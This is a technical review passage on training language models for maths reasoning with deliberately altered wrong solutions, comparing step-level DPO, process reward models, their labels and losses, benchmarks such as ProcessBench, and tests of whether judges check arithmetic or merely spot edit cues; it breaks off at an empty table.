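In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues tested how results change as the data grow. They had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on sets of roughly 8,000 to 128,000 problems. On MATH, standard DPO, which paired right and wrong solutions without regard to where the wrong one failed, did no better than fine-tuning and largely stopped improving as the data grew, even after they adjusted β. DPO on single steps kept improving,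 and did as well as fine-tuning would have with about eight times as many problems.

Their explanation turns on which steps decide the outcome. Let Q be the chance that the model reaches the right final answer from a given point, and A the change in that chance when it writes step i:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If the model solves the pen problem 90% of the time from the start but only 10% of the time after writing "12 × 8 = 98", that step has an advantage, A, of −0.8. Setlur and colleagues estimated Q, the chance of success after a given step, by completing partial solutions many times, much as in Monte Carlo labelling. They cut each wrong solution at its "first pit", the first step after which the model usually fails. They also proved that DPO is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by A, if the two responses share their earlier steps and the training pairs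 follow a particular distribution.

RISE's pairs share their earlier steps, and a planted error usually lowers the chance of success, so A is negative, as the theory requires. But the model itself may almost never write that step. If it writes 98 after "12 × 8 =" once in ten thousand attempts, rejecting 98 prevents almost no mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that a model editing its own work can identify where it tends to go wrong. They did not test this by comparing edits from another model or by measuring how likely the planted steps were.

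The two lines of work seem to conflict on edit distance. Setlur and colleagues found that pairing the correct and incorrect solutions with the largest edit distance between them worked better than standard pairing, whereas RISE keeps the pairs with the smallest distance. But the largest-distance method still did worse than DPO on single steps. In the better methods, the two responses diverge at a chosen step, so edit distance may not matter.

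### Which results share a starting model

Accuracy after training says little about a method when the models started from different places. The table sets out the main comparisons on MATH.

| Comparison | Same starting model? | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| RISE and ordinary DPO | Yes, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 59.9% and 58.2% |
| RISE and Step-DPO, 7B | No | 59.9% and 55.8% |
| RISE and Step-DPO, 72B | Yes, Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.8% and 70.8% |
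| RISE and Step-Controlled DPO | No, Qwen2 and Mistral | 59.9% and 47.7% |
| Step-DPO and ordinary DPO, 7B | Yes, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B | 55.8% and 55.0% |

Xu and colleagues report that RISE beat Step-DPO by 4.1 points at 7 billion parameters, and they describe the two methods as sharing a base. The underlying model was the same, but Step-DPO started from a version that Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned on 299,000 solutions, which scored 54.8%. At 72 billion parameters, both methods started from the same model. Step-DPO scored one point higher on MATH, and the two tied on GSM8K at 94.0%. The RISE team measured the starting model at 68.8% on MATH and the Step-DPO team measured it at 69.4%, so the gains were closer than the final scores, at 1.0 and 1.4 points.

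The prompt and the marking script can affect a MATH score more than the training does. Lai and colleagues list a published score of 59.7% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct but obtained 69.4% with their own prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they list 49.6%, Xu and colleagues measured 52.2%, and Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, measured 54.2%. These scores, from before any further training, differ by up to 4.6 points, which is more than most of the gains in this section.

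In Lin's experiments, which all started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DPO raised MATH accuracy by 0.4 points and Step-DPO by 0.9. Lin's own method, which combines pairs of whole solutions, inferences and single steps, raised it by 2.3. In the RISE experiments, ordinary DPO on the same starting model gained 6.0 points. The two sets of experiments used different training problems, pairs and settings, and the contrast shows how much these can affect the gain, whatever the source of the rejected steps. Lin did not test RISE.

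### Are slips still the common mistakes?

RISE targets slips within a step because GPT-4o classified about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH as one of RISE's five types. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found a much lower share in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They sorted by hand the errors in 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had answered wrongly, and found arithmetic and algebraic errors in 135 of them (23.2%).

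| Model | Test | Who classified | Slips of the targeted kind | Wrong calculations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | GPT-4o | about 75% | about 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | GPT-4o | 71% | 34% |
| Ministral-8B | MATH | GPT-4o | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen2-7B | SVAMP | GPT-4o | 59% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | People | 23% (arithmetic and algebra) | 10% |

The 23.2% and 75% figures use different categories of error. The 23.2% includes 31 cases of miscounting, which RISE does not target, and leaves out some slips that RISE does target. Yoshida and colleagues put substituting the wrong values into a formula (14 problems) under logic, and copying the final answer wrongly (37) under "others". Adding both gives at most 186 problems, or 32%. That is still less than half of 75%, so the different definitions explain only part of the gap.

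The problems also differ, although both samples come from the MATH test. Qwen2-7B failed nearly half of the test, including many easy questions where a slip may be the only error. The Llama-3.3-70B sample contains only problems that this stronger model got wrong, and 282 of the 583 are at the highest of the five difficulty levels. In another 69 cases the model misread a figure, table or graph, which in a text-only model reflects the format more than its mathematical ability.

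The studies also counted errors differently. GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, while Yoshida and colleagues allowed several error classes per problem. They classified by hand because earlier studies had found language models unreliable at sorting errors. Even with the same labeller and test, the share of wrong calculations ranged from 27% to about 60% across three models of similar size.

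Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that slips give way to subtler errors as models improve. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, they collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models on GSM8K, MATH, AQuA and SVAMP, had GPT-4o describe each error, and grouped the descriptions into 39 types. Stronger models made fewer basic computational mistakes and more errors such as neglecting boundary conditions, which made up 2.33% of GPT-4o's errors and none of GPT-3.5-turbo's. But comprehension errors can also become a smaller share. Misunderstanding what the problem asks fell from 13.56% of errors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 8.58% in the 405-billion-parameter one.

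Such a shift would leave less for RISE to correct in stronger models, but the fall from 75% to 23% does not measure its size. The newest of these counts is for Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024, so none of them describes the leading models of 2026. That model's most common type of error, found in 77 problems, was using a theorem whose conditions did not hold. A ten-character edit could imitate some of these mistakes, for instance by changing "x is positive" to "x is real", but a rule that alters only numbers and operators would not produce them.

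Reminding a model of such conditions can help without any training. Yoshida and colleagues added five reminders to the prompt, covering the conditions in the problem, the prerequisites of theorems and the logic of each step, but not arithmetic. Averaged over ten runs on 4,300 MATH problems, Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from 1,110.9 to 1,078.5. Accuracy rose by 0.75 percentage points, close to the average gain from adding RISE's edited pairs to ordinary DPO in much smaller models.

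## Can altered solutions teach a model to judge each step?

Training on planted errors can make a model better at judging maths steps. In a 2025 experiment, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on other models' natural errors from 70.8% to 77.7%, where guessing gives 50%. However, a language model wrote those planted errors, rather than a rule-based program. The clearest experiment with rule-based errors planted them in chains of logic instead of maths solutions, and the resulting process reward model (PRM) was still poor at locating errors in maths.

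### Labels and losses

Suppose a program alters step 3 of the pen solution to 96 + 30 = 128 and recomputes step 4 as 128 − 40 = 88. The labels for the first three steps are clear, but the label for step 4 depends on what the developer wants the PRM to learn.

| Step | Each step on its own | Stop at the first error | Everything after the error is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
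| 5 × 6 = 30 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 96 + 30 = 128 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 128 − 40 = 88 | Correct | No label | Wrong |

Gadetsky and colleagues stop at the first error. Chi and Wang label every later step as wrong, because a step that relies on a false one no longer follows from the problem. A process reward model trained on Chi and Wang's labels has to give 128 − 40 = 88 a low score even though the subtraction is right, so its score has to depend on step 3.

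Most PRMs learn from these labels through a classification loss. Let r_t be the score, between 0 and 1, that the PRM gives step t after reading the problem and the solution up to that step. Let y_t be 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". The loss for one solution is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\left[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

If the PRM scores the first three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they add 0.105, 0.223 and 0.357 to the loss, a total of 0.685. If step 4 is labelled wrong and the PRM scores it 0.6, it adds 0.916, more than the other three steps together.

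Gadetsky and colleagues start from a different quantity, the probability that the first error is at position j in a solution of T steps:

$$\log p(j)=\mathbf{1}[j\le T]\,\log(1-r_j)+\sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

Position T + 1 means that the solution has no error. With the scores above, the probabilities are:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
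| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Step 4 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.086 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.130 |

Supervised training raises the probability of the true position of the first error, here step 3. That probability is 0.504, and its negative log, 0.685, equals the classification loss over the steps up to and including the first error.

Edits also make a third kind of training possible, because they give the PRM a right and a wrong version of the same step after identical earlier steps. A simple ranking loss compares the two:

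$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the PRM's unscaled scores for the correct and the altered step. The loss falls as s⁺ − s⁻ grows, however high or low both scores are. A PRM that gives 96 + 30 = 126 a probability of 0.95 and 96 + 30 = 128 a probability of 0.90 ranks them correctly but would still accept both. The classification loss would penalise the 0.90 heavily, at 2.30. Chi and Wang use a pairwise ranking loss to train a model that takes the goal, the starting facts, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs "true" or "false".

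PRM training removes one shortcut that preference training allows. A PRM scores each step before it processes the next one, so if an edit changes 126 to 128 but leaves 126 in a later line, the PRM can't use that mismatch to reject the altered step. It can still detect the edit from features of the step itself, such as an improbable number.

### Testing a step judge

ProcessBench is a common test of whether a PRM can find natural errors. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People marked the first error in each solution or recorded that there was none.

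The main score, F1, combines the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM locates the error at exactly the right step with the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error.

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that accepts every solution has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores 0. On the GSM8K part, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general maths model used as a judge, accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8 out of 100.

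PRMBench instead uses edited solutions. Each edit determines the error's location and type, so researchers can measure performance on each type separately. But a PRM trained on similar edits could do well on PRMBench by recognising the editing, so ProcessBench is the better test of whether training on planted errors has taught a more general skill.

The other usual test, Best-of-8, has a model write eight solutions to each problem and the PRM choose one. It barely separates good PRMs from bad ones. When Gadetsky and colleagues used it to compare PRMs on three sets of maths problems, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B reached 60.0% accuracy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 60.6%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 28.4 and 73.5. A PRM they trained without correctness labels averaged about 48 on ProcessBench and 60.1% on Best-of-8.

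### Exact positions and noisy ones

When an error is edited into a solution, its position is known in advance, whereas Monte Carlo labelling only estimates it. *SCAN* measured how often that estimate is wrong. It labelled ProcessBench solutions with four completing models, using eight completions per step, and compared the estimated first error with the one people had marked.

Estimates of the error's position were too early mainly on problems that the completing model rarely solved. The stronger Qwen maths model's late estimates were concentrated on problems it usually solved, which fits its greater ability to correct mistakes. Even on problems a model usually got right, its estimate was often a step or so late.

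*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. The two agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which model wrote the completions. The researchers then used a language model to find completions that reached the right answer only by correcting the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose only to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

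In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on the original Monte Carlo labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100. One trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6, and further training lowered the score to 35.8.

In that further training, the PRM's own score replaces a label whenever the two disagree strongly. All three PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same 128,000 solutions:

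| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Monte Carlo, self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, then revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Choosing the most common of the eight final answers gave 75.8% without any PRM. Cleaner labels nearly doubled the F1, but they only made choosing solutions with the PRM about as accurate as this simple vote.

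*SCAN* corrects a step's label by dividing the success rate of completions from that step by the completing model's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If the model solves a problem 50% of the time and 40% of its completions from a step succeed, that step's label becomes 0.8. The method uses these labels from two steps before the estimated error onwards and treats earlier steps as correct. With 197,000 examples, it reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels.

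The altered pen solution doesn't need this correction, because its first error is in step 3 regardless of how well another model would finish the problem. The rise from 30.4 to 57.4 suggests that better labels can help a lot, though it came from natural errors. Planted errors have better labels but also differ from natural ones, so the gain may not carry over.

### Altered chains of logic

Chi and Wang built their training data so that each altered solution has a verified first error and consistent later steps. They worked in formal logic, where a symbolic prover can test whether one statement follows from others.

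The program works backwards from a target conclusion, using rule templates to choose the intermediate facts it needs. The prover confirms each step. In one example, the conclusion is that London, an invented person, learned to navigate by sound. The last step uses a rule that London either grew up by the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. Earlier steps established that London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound.

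To plant an error, the program picks a step and a type of mistake that fits the rule used there. In the London example, it treats "exactly one" as "both or neither" and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound. A digit rule can change any number, but this mistake is possible only where the solution uses an exclusive "or".

The program discards the example if the prover can still derive the new conclusion from the original earlier steps. The prover recomputes any steps after the error as though the false conclusion were true.

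About 21% of the 20,000 training examples contain structural errors, which need different checks because the altered step may state something true. One type applies a rule backwards, another repeats a step, a third makes two steps depend on each other, and a fourth uses a fact before establishing it. In one example of the fourth type, the chain concludes that baking brings a baker joy without first showing that he makes animal-shaped pastries. The missing fact follows from the earlier steps, so a derivability test wouldn't catch the gap. The program checks the order of the steps instead. The altered chain still reaches the correct final conclusion, and its last two steps match those of the correct chain, but they count as wrong because they come after the gap.

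Finally, a language model turns the symbols into prose. It writes one sentence for each fact being true and another for it being false, and both chains use these sentences so that they differ in reasoning and not in wording. The model is told which steps are wrong, but its instructions ban words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "assumes" in the text the PRM will read. This removes the obvious signs of editing, but the model might still phrase wrong steps differently, and Chi and Wang report no test for this.

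One process reward model (PRM) was trained from Llama-3.1-8B and another from Qwen2.5-7B. Each was then used to choose among eight solutions generated by its base model, with each solution rated by its lowest-rated step. The reported scores are averages over seven benchmarks of logic and language inference.

| Method of choosing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model scores the steps | 0.528 | 0.567 |
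| Best comparison model | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| PRM trained on altered chains | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Perfect choice | 0.860 | 0.800 |

The PRMs beat their base models by 0.063 and 0.048, and the Llama version improved with more data, from 0.545 with 5,000 examples to 0.591 with 20,000. Their lead over the comparison models was smaller. A publicly released maths version of Qwen scored 0.610, and the Qwen PRM trained on 20,000 logic examples beat it by only 0.005, even on tests of logic.

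The Llama figures for the most common answer also contain a mistake. The seven benchmark scores average 0.609, not the reported 0.574, and at 0.609 a plain vote would beat the PRM. At least one score must be wrong, because the table gives the vote 0.720 on a temporal reasoning test where a perfect choice from the eight gets 0.604. If that is the only error, the reported average may be right, but the vote still beats the PRM on three of the other six benchmarks. For Qwen, the scores add up correctly and the PRM beats the vote on six of the seven benchmarks.

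### From logic to maths

Chi and Wang also tested the Llama PRM on ProcessBench, although its training data contained logic and no maths. The last two rows of the table show PRMs trained on maths, for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no PRM training | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| With 5,000 altered chains | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
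| With 20,000 altered chains | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

More than half of the training errors are confusions of "exactly one" with "both or neither" or "at least one", or of "and" with "or". These have little to do with arithmetic mistakes, so any improvement on grade-school maths is interesting. On the two olympiad sets, the logic-trained PRM scored about the same as RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels for maths.

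But an F1 of 19.2 is low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 2025 model whose training labels were filtered with the help of a larger model, scores almost four times as high. On eight-step solutions, a judge that guessed, reporting no error half the time and otherwise picking a step at random, would have a = 0.0625 and b = 0.5. Its F1 would be about 11, roughly the same as that of the PRM trained on 5,000 chains.

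The base model's 4.1 is below that level, which suggests it gave nearly the same verdict on every solution. Some of the rise to 19.2 could come from more balanced verdicts rather than better detection. Separate accuracies on faulty and correct solutions would distinguish the two, but Chi and Wang report only F1 for this test.

They also tested general models on 100 of their own altered and correct chains, each with 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first error 82.5% of the time. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5% on the same measures, and GPT-4o scored 47.9% and 16.0%. They report no results for their own PRMs on this test, so it does not show how well training on these errors teaches a model to find them.

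### Training a critic against a model that plants errors

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other on maths. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step as a subtly wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then writes a short analysis and labels the new step correct or incorrect. Unlike a PRM that only outputs a score, the critic can redo a calculation in its analysis before giving its verdict.

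Both copies were first trained on human labels from PRM800K. The generator trained on 13,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and for each pair GPT-4 explained how to turn one step into the other. The critic trained on 21,800 short analyses whose verdicts agreed with the human labels.

Chen and colleagues then used Monte Carlo sampling to check that each planted error was real. They had a language model finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reached the right answer and none from the altered step did. If an altered step were harmless and the solver succeeded 75% of the time, four completions would all fail only once in 256 attempts, so the edit would rarely pass the test. The test also discards real errors that the solver sometimes repairs, such as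 an obvious slip in a sum.

Most attempts to plant an error failed this test. Only 21.5% of the first generator's altered steps passed, rising to 33.6% after two rounds of further training. Without a penalty for steps that failed to derail the solver, the share was 12.1%. Many small changes to a correct step evidently don't stop a model from reaching the right answer.

The two models were then trained with reinforcement learning. When the critic missed a valid planted error, the generator received a reward of +1 and the critic −1. When the critic caught the error, the rewards were reversed. The critic's training data also included correct steps, so it couldn't succeed by marking every step wrong.

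Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors with a simplified version of ProcessBench, in which it judged a single step instead of searching a whole solution for the first error. They took the first wrong step from 1,700 faulty solutions and a random step from 1,700 correct ones, and showed the critic only the text up to that step. Each score averages the share of wrong steps the critic caught and the share of correct steps it accepted, so these scores can't be compared with the F1 scores above.

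| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Critic after human labels only | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Critic after one round of planted errors | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Critic after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

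On ProcessBench, the human-labelled examples raised the score by 8.0 points and the planted errors by another 6.9. The standard error of a difference between two scores on 3,400 steps is about one point, so the 6.9-point gain is far larger than chance would produce, though the 0.9 points from the second round alone may be noise. The overall gain from planted errors is good evidence that they can improve a model's judgement of natural errors, at least when the model has already learned from human labels.

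The results were more mixed on DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning from newer models. After two rounds, the critic accepted 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%, but caught only 52.8% of wrong steps, down from 64.0%. Its average rose only because it raised fewer false alarms.

The choice of opponent also mattered. When Chen and colleagues built the second round from contests between the improved generator and the improved critic, the generator won only 13.2%, and the newly trained critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8 to 72.0. Matching the improved generator with the original critic gave it a 32.5% win rate and produced the final critic. The critic seems to learn little from errors it already catches, and too many of them may do harm. An edit rule can't adapt as the critic improves, because it always makes the same kinds of error.

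The critic also helped models solve problems. It checked each step as a model wrote a solution and made the model rewrite any step it judged wrong, up to five times. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 47.0% to 54.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For the Llama model, a vote over five ordinary attempts did slightly better than the critic alone, at 55.6%, and combining the two reached 62.8%. The paper also highlights a gain on AIME competition problems, from 16.7% with a vote and a human-labelled PRM to 23.3% with a vote and the critic, but the difference is two problems out of 30.

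### Edits by rule, on maths

There is little direct evidence on PRMs trained with maths solutions that a program altered by rule. Chi and Wang used rules but trained on logic. Chen and colleagues trained on maths, but a language model wrote the errors and a solver filtered them. The closest result is from the learned reward on GSM8K described earlier, which became clearly better at separating good reasoning from bad only when number swaps or changed symbols were added to the altered numbers. This suggests that the variety of edits matters, but the result comes from one small model.

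A more direct experiment would train three PRMs from the same base model and the same set of MATH solutions: one with rule-made errors, one with errors that a model planted, and one with the base model's own errors, labelled by humans. Testing all three on ProcessBench, with separate accuracies for faulty and correct solutions, would show how much the exact labels of rule-made errors make up for the errors being less natural.

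## Does the model check the mathematics or recognise the edit?

No published experiment seems to establish whether a model trained on altered maths solutions checks the mathematics or recognises the edit. Researchers have run some of the tests that could establish this, but mostly on models trained on other data. Many of those models respond to the form of a solution when only its correctness should matter.

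A model that checks the mathematics judges a step by whether it follows from the problem and the steps before it, while a model that recognises edits relies on features that the edit rules left in the training data, such as a number that rarely appears after "12 × 8 =". Either model should score highly on new solutions altered by the training rules. Their scores should differ only on solutions where these features don't match correctness, such as those with wrong steps that lack the features or correct steps that have them.

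| Step 1 of the pen solution | Correct? | Looks edited? | A model that checks | A model that recognises edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Yes | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| 12 × 8 = 98 | No | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| 96 = 8 × 12 | Yes | Perhaps | Accepts | May reject |
| 12 × 6 = 72 | No | No | Rejects | Accepts |

A real model may do some of each, so the useful tests measure how much of its success comes from checking.

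### What it takes to expose each edit

A reader can spot some edits from the altered line alone, others only by comparing it with earlier lines, and others only by going back to the problem. If the program leaves the later steps unchanged, an inconsistency with one of them can also reveal the edit.

| Edit | Example | Least evidence that exposes it | Clash with untouched later steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
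| All digits redrawn | 47 × 3 = 10 | The line | Yes |
| Result changed | 12 × 8 = 98 | The line | Yes |
| Operator changed, result kept | 12 + 8 = 96 | The line | No |
| Input changed, result kept | 12 × 9 = 96 | The line | No |
| Subtraction reversed, result kept | 40 − 126 = 86 | The line | No |
| Earlier result miscopied, sum recomputed | 98 + 30 = 128 in step 3 | Earlier lines | Yes |
| Step deleted | 96 + 30 with no step 2 | Earlier lines | No |
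| Step moved forward | Step 3 placed first | Earlier lines | No |
| Operator changed, result recomputed | 12 + 8 = 20 | The problem | Yes |
| Input changed, result recomputed | 12 × 6 = 72 | The problem | Yes |
| Term dropped, result recomputed | 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 126, given as the answer | The problem | No |

If the model can identify the rejected solution in every pair from the altered line alone, training never requires it to read the problem. Such pairs can teach arithmetic, but a model could rank all of them correctly and still accept 12 × 6 = 72 in a solution to a problem that calls for a different calculation.

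Errors that need the least evidence to detect can be harder for a language model to notice than other errors. Li and colleagues (2024) found that, averaged over four tasks, GPT-4 noticed something wrong in 68% of solutions with a planted calculation error and 99% of those with a wrong operator. GLM-4 did so in 47% and 95%. Every solution in their set contained an error, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%, but that bias would help equally on every type of error.

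The clash with a later step matters because small models already rely on comparing steps to find errors. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on solutions that add two single-digit numbers and then state the answer in a sentence. When a solution had 5 + 8 = 16 but then said Jane has 13 apples, the models usually detected the error, though the weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was right on only about 60% of test pairs. When the solution gave 16 both times, Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right on only 12%, and the others also had great difficulty.

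When asked for the sum, all four models could add the numbers correctly every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to certain components in the middle layers, which compare the digits of the two stated numbers before higher layers compute the correct sum. When the researchers copied the internal state of layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's detection of consistent errors improved by around 81%, presumably in percentage points.

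These models had not trained on altered solutions for the experiment, so they already had the shortcut of looking for mismatched numbers. An edit rule that changes 96 to 98 but leaves "96 + 30" in step 3 would reward that shortcut. If the later steps are recomputed, the numbers match, and a small model may have to do the multiplication to find the error.

### Random digits in 12 × 8 = 96

When a program replaces every digit of "12 × 8 = 96" with a random one, as in the experiment by Lahlou and colleagues, only about 0.4% of the resulting equations are true. A model that multiplies the two numbers and checks the product against the stated answer will therefore catch about 99.6% of the altered copies from the equation alone.

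A model can do nearly as well without fully checking the mathematics. The right-hand column below gives the share of pairs in which a model would pick the correct step if it used only the named feature and guessed when that feature didn't help.

| Feature | Altered copies exposed | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A number begins with zero | 19% | 59.5% |
| The product is too big for two digits | 61.4% | 80.7% |
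| The last digit of the product is wrong | 90% | 95% |
| Either of the previous two | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| The product is wrong | 99.6% | 99.8% |

A model can spot a leading zero without doing any arithmetic, and textbook solutions almost never write 05 for 5, so the zero is a pure edit cue. The step contains two two-digit numbers, and each begins with zero one time in ten, so 1 − 0.9² = 19% of copies have at least one leading zero. The share is 10% for step 2, which has only one two-digit number, and 27% for steps 3 and 4. A program can remove this cue by never drawing zero as a first digit.

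A model could catch more of the altered solutions by checking the size of the product. Of the 1,000 ways to fill in the left side, 614 give a product of 100 or more, as in 47 × 3 = 141, so any two-digit answer to these is wrong. Checking the last digit would catch even more, because a random digit matches the last digit of the product only one time in ten. A model that used both checks would rank 98% of pairs correctly without working out a full product.

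Even a model that reads the problem may not be checking the mathematics. In about 99% of the altered copies, at least one of the two numbers being multiplied does not appear in the pen problem. A model could therefore find nearly all the edits to this step by looking for numbers that aren't in the problem, without working out what the numbers count.

A defender of random digits can reply that spotting a false equation is a form of checking, and this is right if the model works out the product. A model that rejects 12 × 8 = 98 because the equation is false has found a real error, of a kind it could also find in a solution no program had altered. Recognising false equations in this way should not count as recognising the edit.

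But the calculation shows that a model can do well on random digits without computing the full product. The size and last-digit shortcuts both miss 12 × 8 = 86, which ends in the right digit and is about the right size. Mistakes in carrying often look like this, because a missed carry changes a digit further left and leaves the last digit unchanged. A test with errors only in the tens column would show whether a model multiplies or approximates.

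The reply also covers only faults that make an equation false. False calculations were among the rarest faults in the *ROSCOE* sample of model-written solutions, so a model that had learned only multiplication would have missed most of their faults. The small models in *The Validation Gap* could add but didn't use the sum to judge a solution, so a model's skill at arithmetic doesn't show that it uses that skill to judge solutions.

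### Tests that separate the two

One useful test is to train a simple classifier to tell correct steps from altered ones without showing it the problem. This works best when the result has been recomputed to match the edit. Without the problem, 12 × 8 = 96 and 12 × 6 = 72 are equally plausible, so a classifier that picks the right one more than half the time must be using a cue left by the edit. If the edit makes the equation false, the classifier could find the error by multiplying, so the researcher has to hide the left side and show only the result. Even then, a random last digit can help identify the edit. A product of two whole numbers is even three times in four, if the numbers are odd as often as even, whereas a random last digit is even half the time. A classifier that picks the even result when only one is even, and guesses otherwise, would be right on 62.5% of pairs.

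Nobody appears to have trained such a classifier on altered maths solutions. The nearest published test removes the problem from the input of existing step scorers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) took solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the scores of two PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved after eight kinds of change. GPT-4o made the changes and filtered them in a second check, and people read the cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5.

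| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Text reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Problem replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

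Removing the problem hardly changed the Qwen scorer's average, so most of its score came from the solution's own lines. The scorer could still be checking each line's arithmetic, and solutions often restate the facts of the problem anyway. It is harder to explain why substituting an unrelated problem, which makes a correct solution worthless, lowered the average less than half as much as changing the numbers in the original problem did. The scorer may be better at detecting that two numbers disagree than that a solution answers a different question.

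The comparison between the two scorers is unreliable because the average score changes don't match the researchers' description of the same data. They describe Skywork as reliably penalising an unrelated problem, with a peak in its score changes around −0.8, and Qwen as mostly missing the mismatch. But Qwen's scores fell more on average, by 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork.

Another test is to hold one edit rule out of training, for instance by training on changed results and testing on changed operators with the result kept. A model that checks arithmetic should do about as well on the new rule, while one that has learned to recognise the old rule's edits should drop towards chance. Errors from both rules should be detectable from the same evidence. Suppose a model is trained only on false equations and tested on 12 × 6 = 72, which is true but wrong for the problem. It might fail because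 it never had to read the problem in training, even if it does check the multiplication. No such test on altered maths solutions seems to exist. Chi and Wang's move from logic to maths was a more distant transfer, and it changed the subject along with the errors.

Making the wrong numbers as plausible as the right ones makes it harder for the model to spot an edit without checking the mathematics. For example, one pair could have 12 × 8 = 96 as the preferred response and 12 × 8 = 98 as the rejected one, while another has 14 × 7 = 98 as preferred and 14 × 7 = 96 as rejected. Each number is right once and wrong once, so the model needs the left side of the equation to choose correctly. A more general method is to pick a wrong number that a language model rates about as likely as the right one.

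To address this, some researchers train the program that plants the errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct steps so that the reward model accepts them, while the reward model learns to reject them, much like the generator and critic of Chen and colleagues. This training discourages obvious cues, since the reward model would catch them. But the generator could still leave subtler ones, and neither method includes a measurement that would rule this out.

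| Test | Run on maths solutions? |
|---|---|
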